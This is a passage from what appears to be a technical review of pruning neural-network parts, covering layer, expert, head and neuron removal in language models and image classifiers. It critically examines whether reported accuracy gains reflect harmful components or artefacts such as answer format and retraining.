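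Chen and colleagues also analyzed a simplified one-layer model to see why the feed-forward layer picks up the generic character. Every sequence has the same generic character after the trigger, so the training examples all push the feed-forward weights in the same direction, and the layer can learn the character from a few examples. In the attention layer, the same signal is weaker by a factor of the vocabulary size, and learning it reliably takes many more examples. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic character, the gradient favours attending to the real answer. In a model with no feed-forward layers, they found the generic association in the smaller singular values of an attention matrix, much like the part that favours "the" in the Madrid example. They proved this for a small case with two possible answers.

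The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. In Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, LASER cut the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 49.9% to 2.7%, and raised that of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0%. But the intact model completed the prompt with "the north of Spain", which is true, and gave "Spain" immediately when the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of". A test that scores only the next word counts "the" as a mistake, so part of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact probably reflects more direct answers rather than better recall.

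Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on GSM8K, giving the models between one and eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

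Pruning raised all three models' scores with one or two examples and lowered them with four or eight. Each intact model's best score was higher than any of its scores after pruning. Chen and colleagues suggest that pruning helps reasoning from the context by removing misleading associations. If so, one might expect it to help at least as much with more examples. Perhaps pruning and worked examples both push the model towards the expected form of answer, so pruning adds little once there are enough examples.

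### Removing whole layers

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) removed entire layers, including their heads and neurons. Its method, TALE, tries removing each layer in turn, permanently deletes the one whose removal gives the highest accuracy, and repeats this on the shorter model. It stops when accuracy falls more than 8% below the intact model's, and returns the most accurate version it found.

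The search used 500 to 1,500 validation examples per task. In Llama 3.1 8B, it deleted only layer 3 for hard GSM8K problems, only layer 21 for MMLU, and layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32 for ARC-Easy, a school science test. It deleted the same layers with 500 examples as with 1,000.

Naim and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. The table shows the gain in percentage points, with the number of layers removed in brackets. ARC-Challenge is a harder version of ARC-Easy. CommonsenseQA and Winogrande test common sense, and the BIG-Bench task is to evaluate logical expressions.

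| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Lucie 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.6 (5) | 0.8 (2) | 2.4 (5) | 4.1 (6) | 20.9 (3) |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.8 (4) | 5.5 (2) | 2.6 (6) | 5.8 (7) | 4.8 (1) |
| BoolQ | 1.2 (3) | 2.8 (4) | 2.8 (6) | 23.8 (5) | 4.9 (5) |
| MMLU | 5.0 (1) | 2.9 (5) | 5.1 (2) | 21.6 (8) | 8.5 (2) |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 (3) | 4.1 (2) | 4.1 (4) | 14.2 (3) | 6.7 (2) |
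| Winogrande | 2.8 (4) | 5.2 (3) | 6.3 (10) | 3.6 (5) | 2.0 (5) |
| BIG-Bench | 8.4 (5) | 2.4 (6) | 6.4 (9) | 7.6 (9) | 1.2 (2) |
| Hard GSM8K | 22.0 (1) | 19.1 (2) | 7.9 (2) | 3.6 (1) | 4.5 (1) |
| MATH500 | 5.5 (1) | 9.0 (2) | 8.0 (1) | 8.0 (2) | 4.0 (1) |

Accuracy rose in all 45 cases, with a median gain of 4.9 points, but the largest gains are the hardest to interpret. Lucie, a French-English model, scored 21.4% on MMLU before pruning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model could produce only one token, which had to be the letter of an option, so before pruning it must often have produced something else. Much of its 21.6-point gain may come from answering in the right format.

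The mathematics results have a similar problem. The models had to show their working and put the answer at the end, but Naim and colleagues cut them off after 200 tokens, so a removal that only shortened the working would raise the score. The starting scores also differed widely between two splits of the hard GSM8K problems. Llama got 15.1% on one and 39.0% on the other, and the larger Qwen got 7.9% and 43.8%. Several of the scores on the first split are exact multiples of 1/89, which suggests a test of only 89 questions. With eight worked examples in its prompt, Llama scored 60.7% without pruning, and the search found no layer worth removing.

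The smaller gains on multiple-choice tests are more convincing. Naim and colleagues repeated some of these tests by comparing the probabilities Llama gave to the listed options, so it couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format. Removing three to six layers still raised accuracy by 5.2 points on BoolQ, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA, and 3.0 on both Winogrande and HellaSwag.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

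If pruning mainly fits the model to a task's format, most of its benefit should disappear once the model has been fine-tuned on the task. The table shows Llama's accuracy.

| Task | Intact | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 53.8% | 56.7% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| MMLU | 54.9% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2% | 75.3% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
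| GSM8K | 15.1% | 37.1% | 42.7% | 54.0% | 50.9% |

On every task, pruning helped less after fine-tuning than before it. On MMLU, it added 5.0 points before fine-tuning and only 0.6 after. Pruning before fine-tuning made no real difference on MMLU or CommonsenseQA, but seemed to help on Winogrande and GSM8K. Naim and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers is easier to train. On Winogrande, though, fine-tuning alone improved accuracy much more than pruning alone.

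### Accuracy on other tasks

Naim and colleagues don't report how the model pruned for each task performs on the other eight, but their other results suggest that such models often lose accuracy on those tasks. Removing early layers from Llama reduced accuracy on common-sense tasks to nearly zero, although removing layer 3 improved accuracy on hard GSM8K problems.

They also built two shared models by deleting layers that the search had found removable for at least 75% of the tasks in a group. One, without layers 19, 22, 23 and 27, gained 0.8 points on ARC-Easy but lost 0.9 on ARC-Challenge, 3.6 on Winogrande and 7.5 on CommonsenseQA. The other gained 0.5 points on BoolQ but lost 8.0 on the BIG-Bench task. Removing layers that looked safe to remove for most of the tasks therefore still caused clear losses on some of them. They chose these layers to shorten the model as much as possible, not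 to maximize its accuracy, so a shared model with fewer layers removed might do better.

These losses fit with conflict between tasks. To see whether layers can be harmful without such conflict, Naim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one task, predicting the values of linear functions from examples, and report that some layers still made its predictions worse. However, they plot the layer-by-layer predictions only for $f(x) = x$. A layer that hurts on that function may help on others, so the plot doesn't show that the layer was harmful for the training task as a whole.

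One result comes closer to supporting the strong hypothesis that some parts are bad for nearly everything. After TALE removed about 10% of Lucie, its perplexity fell from 46.1 to 36.4 on Wikipedia text and from 52.5 to 43.8 on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels. Llama's perplexity rose slightly on both. Lucie was trained on 3 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, and Naim and colleagues suspect that less thoroughly trained models gain more from pruning. Lucie was also later trained for conversation, which could have made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

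### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which ones process each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 for each token, while Mixtral has 8 and uses 2. The layer adds the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. Since all the experts have to stay in memory, engineers remove some of them to save space.

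Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. Training therefore usually adds a penalty for uneven use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, \pi_i$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $\pi_i$ its average probability. With two experts, the sum times $E$ is 1 if they share the work equally and 2 if one does everything. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, compare gpt-oss, where the strength $\lambda$ was 0.9, with Mixtral, where it was about 0.001. The router in gpt-oss spreads its probabilities much more evenly.

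The researchers removed a quarter of the experts from each model in several ways, including their own method, MESA, which is designed to protect whichever subject area would lose the largest share of its routing. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Experts removed | gpt-oss perplexity | gpt-oss accuracy | Mixtral perplexity | Mixtral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
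| None | 126.0 | 88.9% | 4.8 | 31.4% |
| At random | 41.0 | 78.5% | 8.3 | 20.7% |
| Lowest router probability | 83.3 | 83.2% | 14.4 | 3.0% |
| Lowest probability times output size (REAP) | 145.0 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 35.0% |
| MESA | 107.1 | 92.9% | 16.4 | 3.5% |

In Mixtral, every removal raised perplexity, and the methods that raised it most also did worst on GSM8K. In gpt-oss, removing a random quarter of the experts cut perplexity by two thirds but lowered accuracy by ten points. Someone who measured only perplexity would conclude that those experts had been hurting the model. LASER had the opposite effect on GPT-J, which answered more questions correctly but predicted text slightly less well.

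Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the drop in perplexity to the even routing. If the router gives all 32 experts similar scores, its choice of four is partly arbitrary, and they argue that a smaller pool steers tokens towards the strongest experts. But random removal, which deletes strong experts as often as weak ones, produced the lowest perplexity of all. Another possibility is that gpt-oss, whose perplexity was already very high, had become specialized in answering questions at the expense of predicting plain text. Damaging that specialization could then improve its predictions of Wikipedia while hurting its mathematics. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The two models differ in many ways besides $\lambda$, and the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in gpt-oss rests on five configurations.

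The 4-point gain on GSM8K with MESA is probably real, since it is about 50 questions and the method chose experts by their routing, not by their effect on accuracy. But the same removal lowered accuracy on 9 of the 11 benchmarks, including by 13 points on AIME, a harder mathematics test. In Mixtral, a method that searched for how many experts to remove from each layer raised GSM8K accuracy to 40.6% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.5% to 56.7%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also used MESA to remove a quarter of the experts from two other models, OLMoE and Gemma 4. Accuracy fell on all six tasks they report for OLMoE and all eleven for Gemma 4.

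## Pruning for compression guided by attribution

The sign of the attribution score affects whether pruning the lowest-scoring parts of a network can raise its accuracy or only preserve it. A signed score ranks harmful parts lowest, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall as pruning continues. An unsigned score, like the importance score of Michel and colleagues, ranks parts that have little effect lowest and doesn't distinguish harmful parts from useful ones.

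Removing the lowest-scoring parts usually preserves or lowers accuracy. The reported gains are small, or come with extra training that could explain them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the credit for one output among the neurons that produced it, working backwards from the last layer. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used it to decide which filters to remove from image classifiers. They give the output for the right class a relevance of 1. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them raised its input:

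$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero.

Suppose two neurons feed the output for "cat". Neuron A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it adds 3. Neuron B has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1, so it adds 1. Their relevances are 3/4 and 1/4. If B's weight were −1 instead, B would lower the "cat" output by 1. Its negative product would count as zero, so the relevances would become 1 and 0.

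A neuron that lowers the output for the right answer therefore gets the same score as an idle one, and pruning from the lowest score up removes both early. But a relevance of zero doesn't show that a neuron is harmful. If B also lowered the output for "dog" by 5, it would widen the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 4, and removing it could cause a mistake.

### Pruning image classifiers

Yeom and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one on a smaller dataset. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 5% of filters and fine-tuned again. They compared relevance with three older criteria: the size of a filter's weights, the size of its gradient, and the Taylor criterion, a linear estimate of how much removing the filter would change the loss. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for one of the classifiers, VGG-16.

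| Dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Taylor | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 15 | 55% | 88.59 | 82.07 | 82.72 | 83.00 | 83.99 |
| Event 8 | 55% | 95.95 | 90.19 | 90.55 | 91.79 | 93.29 |
| Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.36 | 97.90 | 97.19 | 97.54 | 98.24 |
| Oxford Flowers | 70% | 82.26 | 71.84 | 70.53 | 72.11 | 74.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04 | 93.36 | 93.05 | 93.29 | 93.42 |

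Pruning by relevance gave the best results, but accuracy still fell on four of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.4 points with all four pruning criteria. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, also rose there by 1.7 to 2.2 points with the same criteria.

The four criteria probably didn't all select the same harmful filters. In tests on small networks, relevance and the other criteria mostly selected different neurons to remove first. But the pruned versions of VGG-16 all had fewer filters than the unpruned network and six extra rounds of fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues suggest that early gains like this one come from removing filters for ImageNet classes that the new dataset doesn't contain. Their comparison doesn't include a network that received the extra fine-tuning but kept all its filters, so it can't separate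 the effect of removing filters from the effect of fine-tuning.

They also pruned without fine-tuning, which is a more direct test because the remaining weights stay the same. They kept only the cat and dog outputs of four ImageNet classifiers, then scored the filters using ten photographs of each animal. When they pruned by relevance, accuracy rose slightly at first and then stayed close to 100%, apart from a temporary drop in VGG-16 in 2 of 20 runs. Accuracy fell significantly when they used the other criteria. A small gain is plausible because a network built to recognize a thousand classes computes much that is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs.

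Pruning by relevance did not improve accuracy in the small networks, which did only the task they were trained for. When relevance was scored with five examples per class, removing a third of the neurons lowered accuracy from 99.90% to 99.86% on one task, from 100% to 99.89% on another and from 94.95% to 91.85% on the hardest.

### Gains that come from retraining

A common way to prune is to train a network, delete its smallest weights, train it again and repeat. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, about a tenth of the original weights are left after ten rounds. The pruned network has then had roughly eleven times as much training as the original.

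In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave unpruned image classifiers the same extra training that pruned ones receive. On ordinary data, these networks did at least as well on new images as the best pruned ones. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, extra training alone matched every pruned network that kept more than 1% of its weights. The best pruned networks also had a lower training loss than the original networks, so the originals had not been fully trained.

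The results were different when Jin and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images. Pruning then raised VGG-16's accuracy by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points respectively, which was 3.6 to 34.2 points more than extra training alone.

A large network can memorize wrong labels. The training loss of the unpruned VGG-16 was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones, so it had learned both about equally well. After pruning, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97. With few weights left, the network learned the real pattern but did not fit many of the wrong labels. Limiting what a network can fit is a form of regularization.

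Such a gain doesn't show that the deleted weights were harmful. Jin and colleagues trained narrower networks from scratch on the mislabelled data, which came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones. The narrower networks never contained the deleted weights, so most of the benefit came from being small during training. Some of the deleted weights may have stored wrong labels, but retraining changes all the remaining weights, so a gain measured afterwards can't be credited to the deletion. Testing whether the deleted weights did harm requires measuring accuracy after deleting them and before any further training.

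This also offers a simpler explanation for the 2019 gain on CIFAR-10. Yeom and colleagues had fine-tuned VGG-16 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before pruning, but the network may still have been improving.

### Comparing criteria on one language model

Recent comparisons on language models often skip retraining. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library for swapping scoring methods. They used it to score the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 128 examples that were not in the test set and to remove the lowest-scoring 30%. They then tested the pruned model on BoolQ.

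Several of the criteria come from research on circuits. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, needs pairs of prompts with different answers. It scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $x'_u$ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and the derivative shows how the task measure $\mathcal{L}$ responds to the input of $v$. This applies the straight-line estimate described earlier to a single connection. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that each pruned model kept, as reported, and the accuracy this implies, given that the intact model scored 75.5%.

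| Criterion | What the score measures | Share kept | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | | 100% | 75.5% | 11.05 |
| Taylor | Estimated change in loss if removed | 102.7% | 77.5% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | Strength in a learned mask that keeps the task working with few components | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | As EAP, with the gradient averaged along a path adapted to the model | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56.0 |
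| EAP | Estimated effect of swapping in the other prompt's output | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | As EAP, with the gradient averaged along a straight path | 57.1% | 43.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | Nothing | 51.9% | 39.2% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Share of the answer traced forward from the component | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Size of the weights | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Size of the weights times size of their inputs | 50.1% | 37.8% | 13,000 |

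The worst models probably couldn't do the task at all, even with "about half the accuracy". Guessing at random on a yes/no test gives about 50%, and the three lowest scores are all within 0.1 points of 37.8%. Three differently damaged models would hardly score so similarly unless they gave the same answer to nearly every question. Seth and colleagues say that the models pruned by magnitude, by Wanda and at random produced degenerate outputs.

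If that one answer is right 37.8% of the time, always giving the other answer would score 62.2%. The intact model beats this by 13 points, but the model pruned by EAP beats it by only 3, so "86.6% of base accuracy" greatly overstates how much ability remained after pruning.

Only the Taylor criterion raised accuracy, by 2.0 points. This was the best of nine results from one model, one task and one random seed. The same removal raised perplexity on Wikipedia text more than eightfold, so it badly damaged the model's general language ability. The gain may also have little to do with understanding the passages. In another experiment, with a different evaluation procedure and 300 questions, the same unpruned model scored only 41.3% on BoolQ. If the evaluation procedure can change the score that much, a slight change in how often the pruned model answers "yes" or "no" could easily produce a two-point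 gain.

EAP-IG did much worse than EAP in the pruning test, which is surprising because Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that circuits chosen by EAP-IG reproduce a model's behaviour better. Across ten criteria, those whose circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better tended to preserve less accuracy when used to guide pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). Seth and colleagues warn that this figure describes one model and task, and that the correlation changes sign on other tasks.

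Part of the reason may be that the components that explain an answer differ from those that keep the model working. A component with the same output on both prompts in a pair gets an EAP score of zero, because it doesn't help to tell them apart. Pruning then removes it, even though the model may need that output on every prompt. This doesn't explain why EAP-IG did worse than EAP, since both use the same pairs of prompts.

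### Scoring heads by removing them

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* measures the effect of each head directly. Its method, CAP, switches off one head at a time and records the increase in loss, $\Delta$, on a few hundred reasoning questions. It converts this into an importance factor between 1 and 10:

$$I = 1 + 9\,\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}$$

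CAP then multiplies the size of each weight in the head by this factor and deletes the weights whose products are lowest across the whole model.

The factor keeps the sign of $\Delta$, so the most harmful head gets the least protection, but it may get barely less than an idle head. Suppose that removing the most harmful head lowers the loss by 0.01 and removing the most useful one raises it by 0.99. The harmful head then gets a factor of 1, an idle head gets 1.09, and the useful head gets 10. The method also deletes only a head's smallest weights at first, which may leave most of a harmful head's output in place.

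The table shows accuracy in percent after deleting 10%, 20% or 50% of the weights, with Wanda for comparison. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Model and task | Intact | Wanda 10% | CAP 10% | Wanda 20% | CAP 20% | Wanda 50% | CAP 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 59.5 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
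| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 70.8 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 42.9 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 11.5 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.2 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 52.6 |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 61% for CAP over Wanda (70.8% against 43.9%). The intact model scored 81.1% on the same test, about ten points more than the model pruned with CAP. Every pruned version of Llama did worse than the intact model.

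CAP beat the intact model in four of its eighteen results, all with Mistral, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Wanda, which doesn't use the head scores, beat the intact model in three, by up to 3.5 points. The small gains therefore don't seem to depend on knowing which heads matter.

Some of the other results suggest that answer format affected the scores. Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 34.2% when CAP deleted a tenth of the weights, but was 52.6% when it deleted half. Deleting more weights is very unlikely to have restored Mistral's knowledge of science. The test counted only answers given on a final line in a required format, so a model that knew the answer but wrote it differently got no credit. Changes in answer format could also explain gains of one or two points.

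CAP collapses on Llama at 50%, probably because it gives every neuron in a layer the average importance of that layer's heads instead of measuring the neurons' effects.

### Which tokens to score

Researchers who remove a head and measure the loss still have to choose which tokens to measure it on. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested the effect of this choice in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two were ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and two were DeepSeek models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and each had 1.5 or 7 billion weights.

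The loss on the final answer is a poor measure for ranking heads, because the model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to repeat it. This loss was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the models gave the right tokens a probability of at least 99.6%. Few heads can change a prediction this certain. In the two DeepSeek models, a single head received at least 97% of the total importance, which left almost nothing to rank the others by.

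Mishra compared this with scoring heads by the loss on the reasoning itself. For each model, he removed the heads with the lowest reasoning scores until accuracy on GSM8K fell by half, which took 40 of 336 heads in the small DeepSeek model and 44 of 336 in the small Qwen model. Removing the same number of heads by their answer scores gave accuracies 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than removing them by their reasoning scores. The reasoning scores did better in all five repetitions for each model, each with a new sample of scoring examples. For the larger models, the estimated advantage of the reasoning scores was −1.1 and +20.5 points, but there were only three repetitions and the results varied too much to draw a conclusion.

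The near-zero loss on the answer can't fully explain why pruning by it worked badly. Mishra also scored heads by the loss on the answer after deleting the reasoning from the prompt. This made the answer hard to predict, so the loss was far from zero, but pruning by these scores worked just as badly. The important thing was to measure the loss on the tokens where the model does its reasoning.

Even with the better scores, accuracy stayed near its original level only for the first removals, then fell steeply. Removing the lowest-scoring 12 to 13% of heads halved it in the small models.

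### Neurons with effects too small to measure

Mishra next tried to measure the effects of single neurons in the small DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 of them. The median effect on the loss was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that he estimated rounding errors could produce. When he ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.06. It rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

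He then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which suggested that removing any of them would lower the loss. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases, so pruning based on the summed scores would have deleted useful neurons.

Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. A small error that shifts every measurement in the same direction could also explain the result. The individual effects were smaller than rounding error, and a hundred slightly biased measurements would add up to a sum with the same sign every time. Either way, this model's single-neuron scores are not a sound basis for choosing what to remove.

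### Removing single heads at random

In an appendix, Mishra reports a small experiment on individual heads but draws no conclusion from it. Removing the most important head cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6% in the small DeepSeek model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the large one. For comparison, he removed three random heads from the early layers of each model, one at a time. In the large model, two of these removals changed accuracy by less than two points, but the other lowered it by 45.4 points.

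For the small model, he lists accuracy drops of −0.4, 3.2 and −4.6 points. A negative drop is a gain, so removing one randomly picked head appears to have raised accuracy by 4.6 points, or 23 questions out of 500. That is more than most of the gains Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found by searching. But removing a head can change a long chain of written reasoning from its first few words, which may change many answers. If the removal switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about ten questions. The gain could therefore be a real effect or unusually good luck, and six heads across two models are too few to show how often removing a random head helps this much.

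## Parts that oppose the right answer and are still useful

Removing a head can raise the right answer's logit on a test and still make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The best-known example comes from indirect object identification, the name task described earlier for GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two later heads then lower the logit of "Mary", but not enough to change the model's answer. These negative heads are head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero.

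### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what else the layer 10 head does on ordinary web text. Its main role is to suppress a word that earlier components predict and that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love". The head attends from the current position to the earlier "love", because that word matches the prediction, and lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

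The head suppresses any word that is both in the text and strongly predicted, whether or not the prediction is right. In the name task, it suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict that name and it appears in the text.

McDougall and colleagues checked this account against the head's weights. They calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They also sampled the tokens where the head reduced the loss most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression.

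To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped out everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those words' logits. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using a measure called KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $D_{\text{strip}}$ is the average divergence with the stripped-down head and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the average divergence when they mean-ablated the head's direct contribution to the logits, the share explained is

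$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{strip}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

This came to 76.9%. The figure slightly overstates how much copy suppression explains, because parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads. Copy suppression explained 45% when the comparison instead used the size of the change in loss on each token.

### Harm on one prompt, help on average

Ablating the head raised the model's average loss on web text, so the head is useful overall. The paper is unclear about how much the loss rose. One chart implies a rise of about 0.01, while a footnote puts the head's direct effect above 0.05. Both figures are small compared with a total loss of about 3.

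The head hurt the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helped. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, and two heads in the model do harm on most tokens even though they help on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a model chooses between a word already in the text and a new word. Earlier heads put the repeated word ahead by 2 logits, but the repeated word is right only 60% of the time. A suppressing head cuts the lead to 0.5 logits. The table gives the loss.

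| Right answer | Share of prompts | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 60% | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| New word | 40% | 2.13 | 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The head increases the loss on most prompts but reduces the average, because it prevents very large losses on some of the others. It lowers the probability the model gives the repeated word from 88% to 62%, which is close to how often that word is right. Accuracy is 60% with or without the head, because the repeated word is always the model's top prediction. A test like the name task contains only prompts from the first row, where the head always increases the loss.

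McDougall and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The head's direct contribution made the model less overconfident, while most other heads made it more overconfident. (One sentence in their appendix gives the opposite direction, but it contradicts the rest of the analysis and is probably a mistake.) They don't claim the head formed for this reason. It may instead have formed to correct naive copying by earlier heads.

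The same paper suggests that each token's starting vector does slight harm on ordinary text by staying in the residual stream. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted it just after the first layer's neurons had added their output, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. The documents came from a replica of GPT-2's training data, so this is rare, though tiny, evidence for the strong hypothesis. Training may have been unable to remove the leftover vector because GPT-2 uses the same stored vectors to read tokens and to score them at the end, so shrinking them would have affected both.

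### Neurons that only lower confidence

Some neurons lower the model's confidence without opposing any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports them in the last layer of models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. They rely on normalization, one of the rescaling steps left out of the equations for a transformer layer. Before the final readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. These neurons lengthen the stream by adding a vector in a direction that the readout almost ignores. The model then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

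Suppose two tokens have logits of 6 and 4, so the first has a probability of 88%. If a neuron halves both logits, the probability falls to 73%, but the first token is still the model's top prediction. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 if that token is right, and falls from 2.13 to 1.31 if it is wrong. The neuron lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about one time in five. Stolfo and colleagues report the same trade-off in real models, where neurons that lower confidence raise the loss when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong.

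### Copying appears before suppression

If suppression corrects naive copying, the copying should appear first during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested this in *Copying Before Suppression* with Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved versions of each model throughout training. On the name task, they counted how often the model preferred the right name to the repeated one.

The version with 160 million weights started near 50%, fell to 32% by step 2,000 of 143,000, and later rose to almost 100%. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine other training runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below 50%.

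Dahiya and Blondin then looked for heads that caused the mistakes at the low point. They chose heads on one set of prompts, replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, and tested the effect on different names and sentences. The replacement shifted all four models' preference towards the right name, by 0.18 to 0.80 logits. When they changed the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution followed the new name, so the heads were copying. These heads hurt performance on this task while the model was rapidly improving overall.

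The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at that point. In the smallest of the three main models, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name, but a thousand steps later it gave 85%. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head's weights into the early model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. Across the three main models, copying the weights closed between 35% and 68% of the logit gap between the early and fully trained models.

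The model therefore recovered at least partly by developing a part that counteracts the copying. Suppression helps with the task here because it makes the wrong name less likely, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first, but it may be because suppression is useful only once the model has started copying.

### Writers and cancellers

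Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt. A function vector is a combination of head outputs that can make a model perform such a task without the examples. The heads behind function vectors respond to the examples' labels. Among heads that respond this way, Wang found some that support the right answer (writers) and others that oppose it (cancellers).

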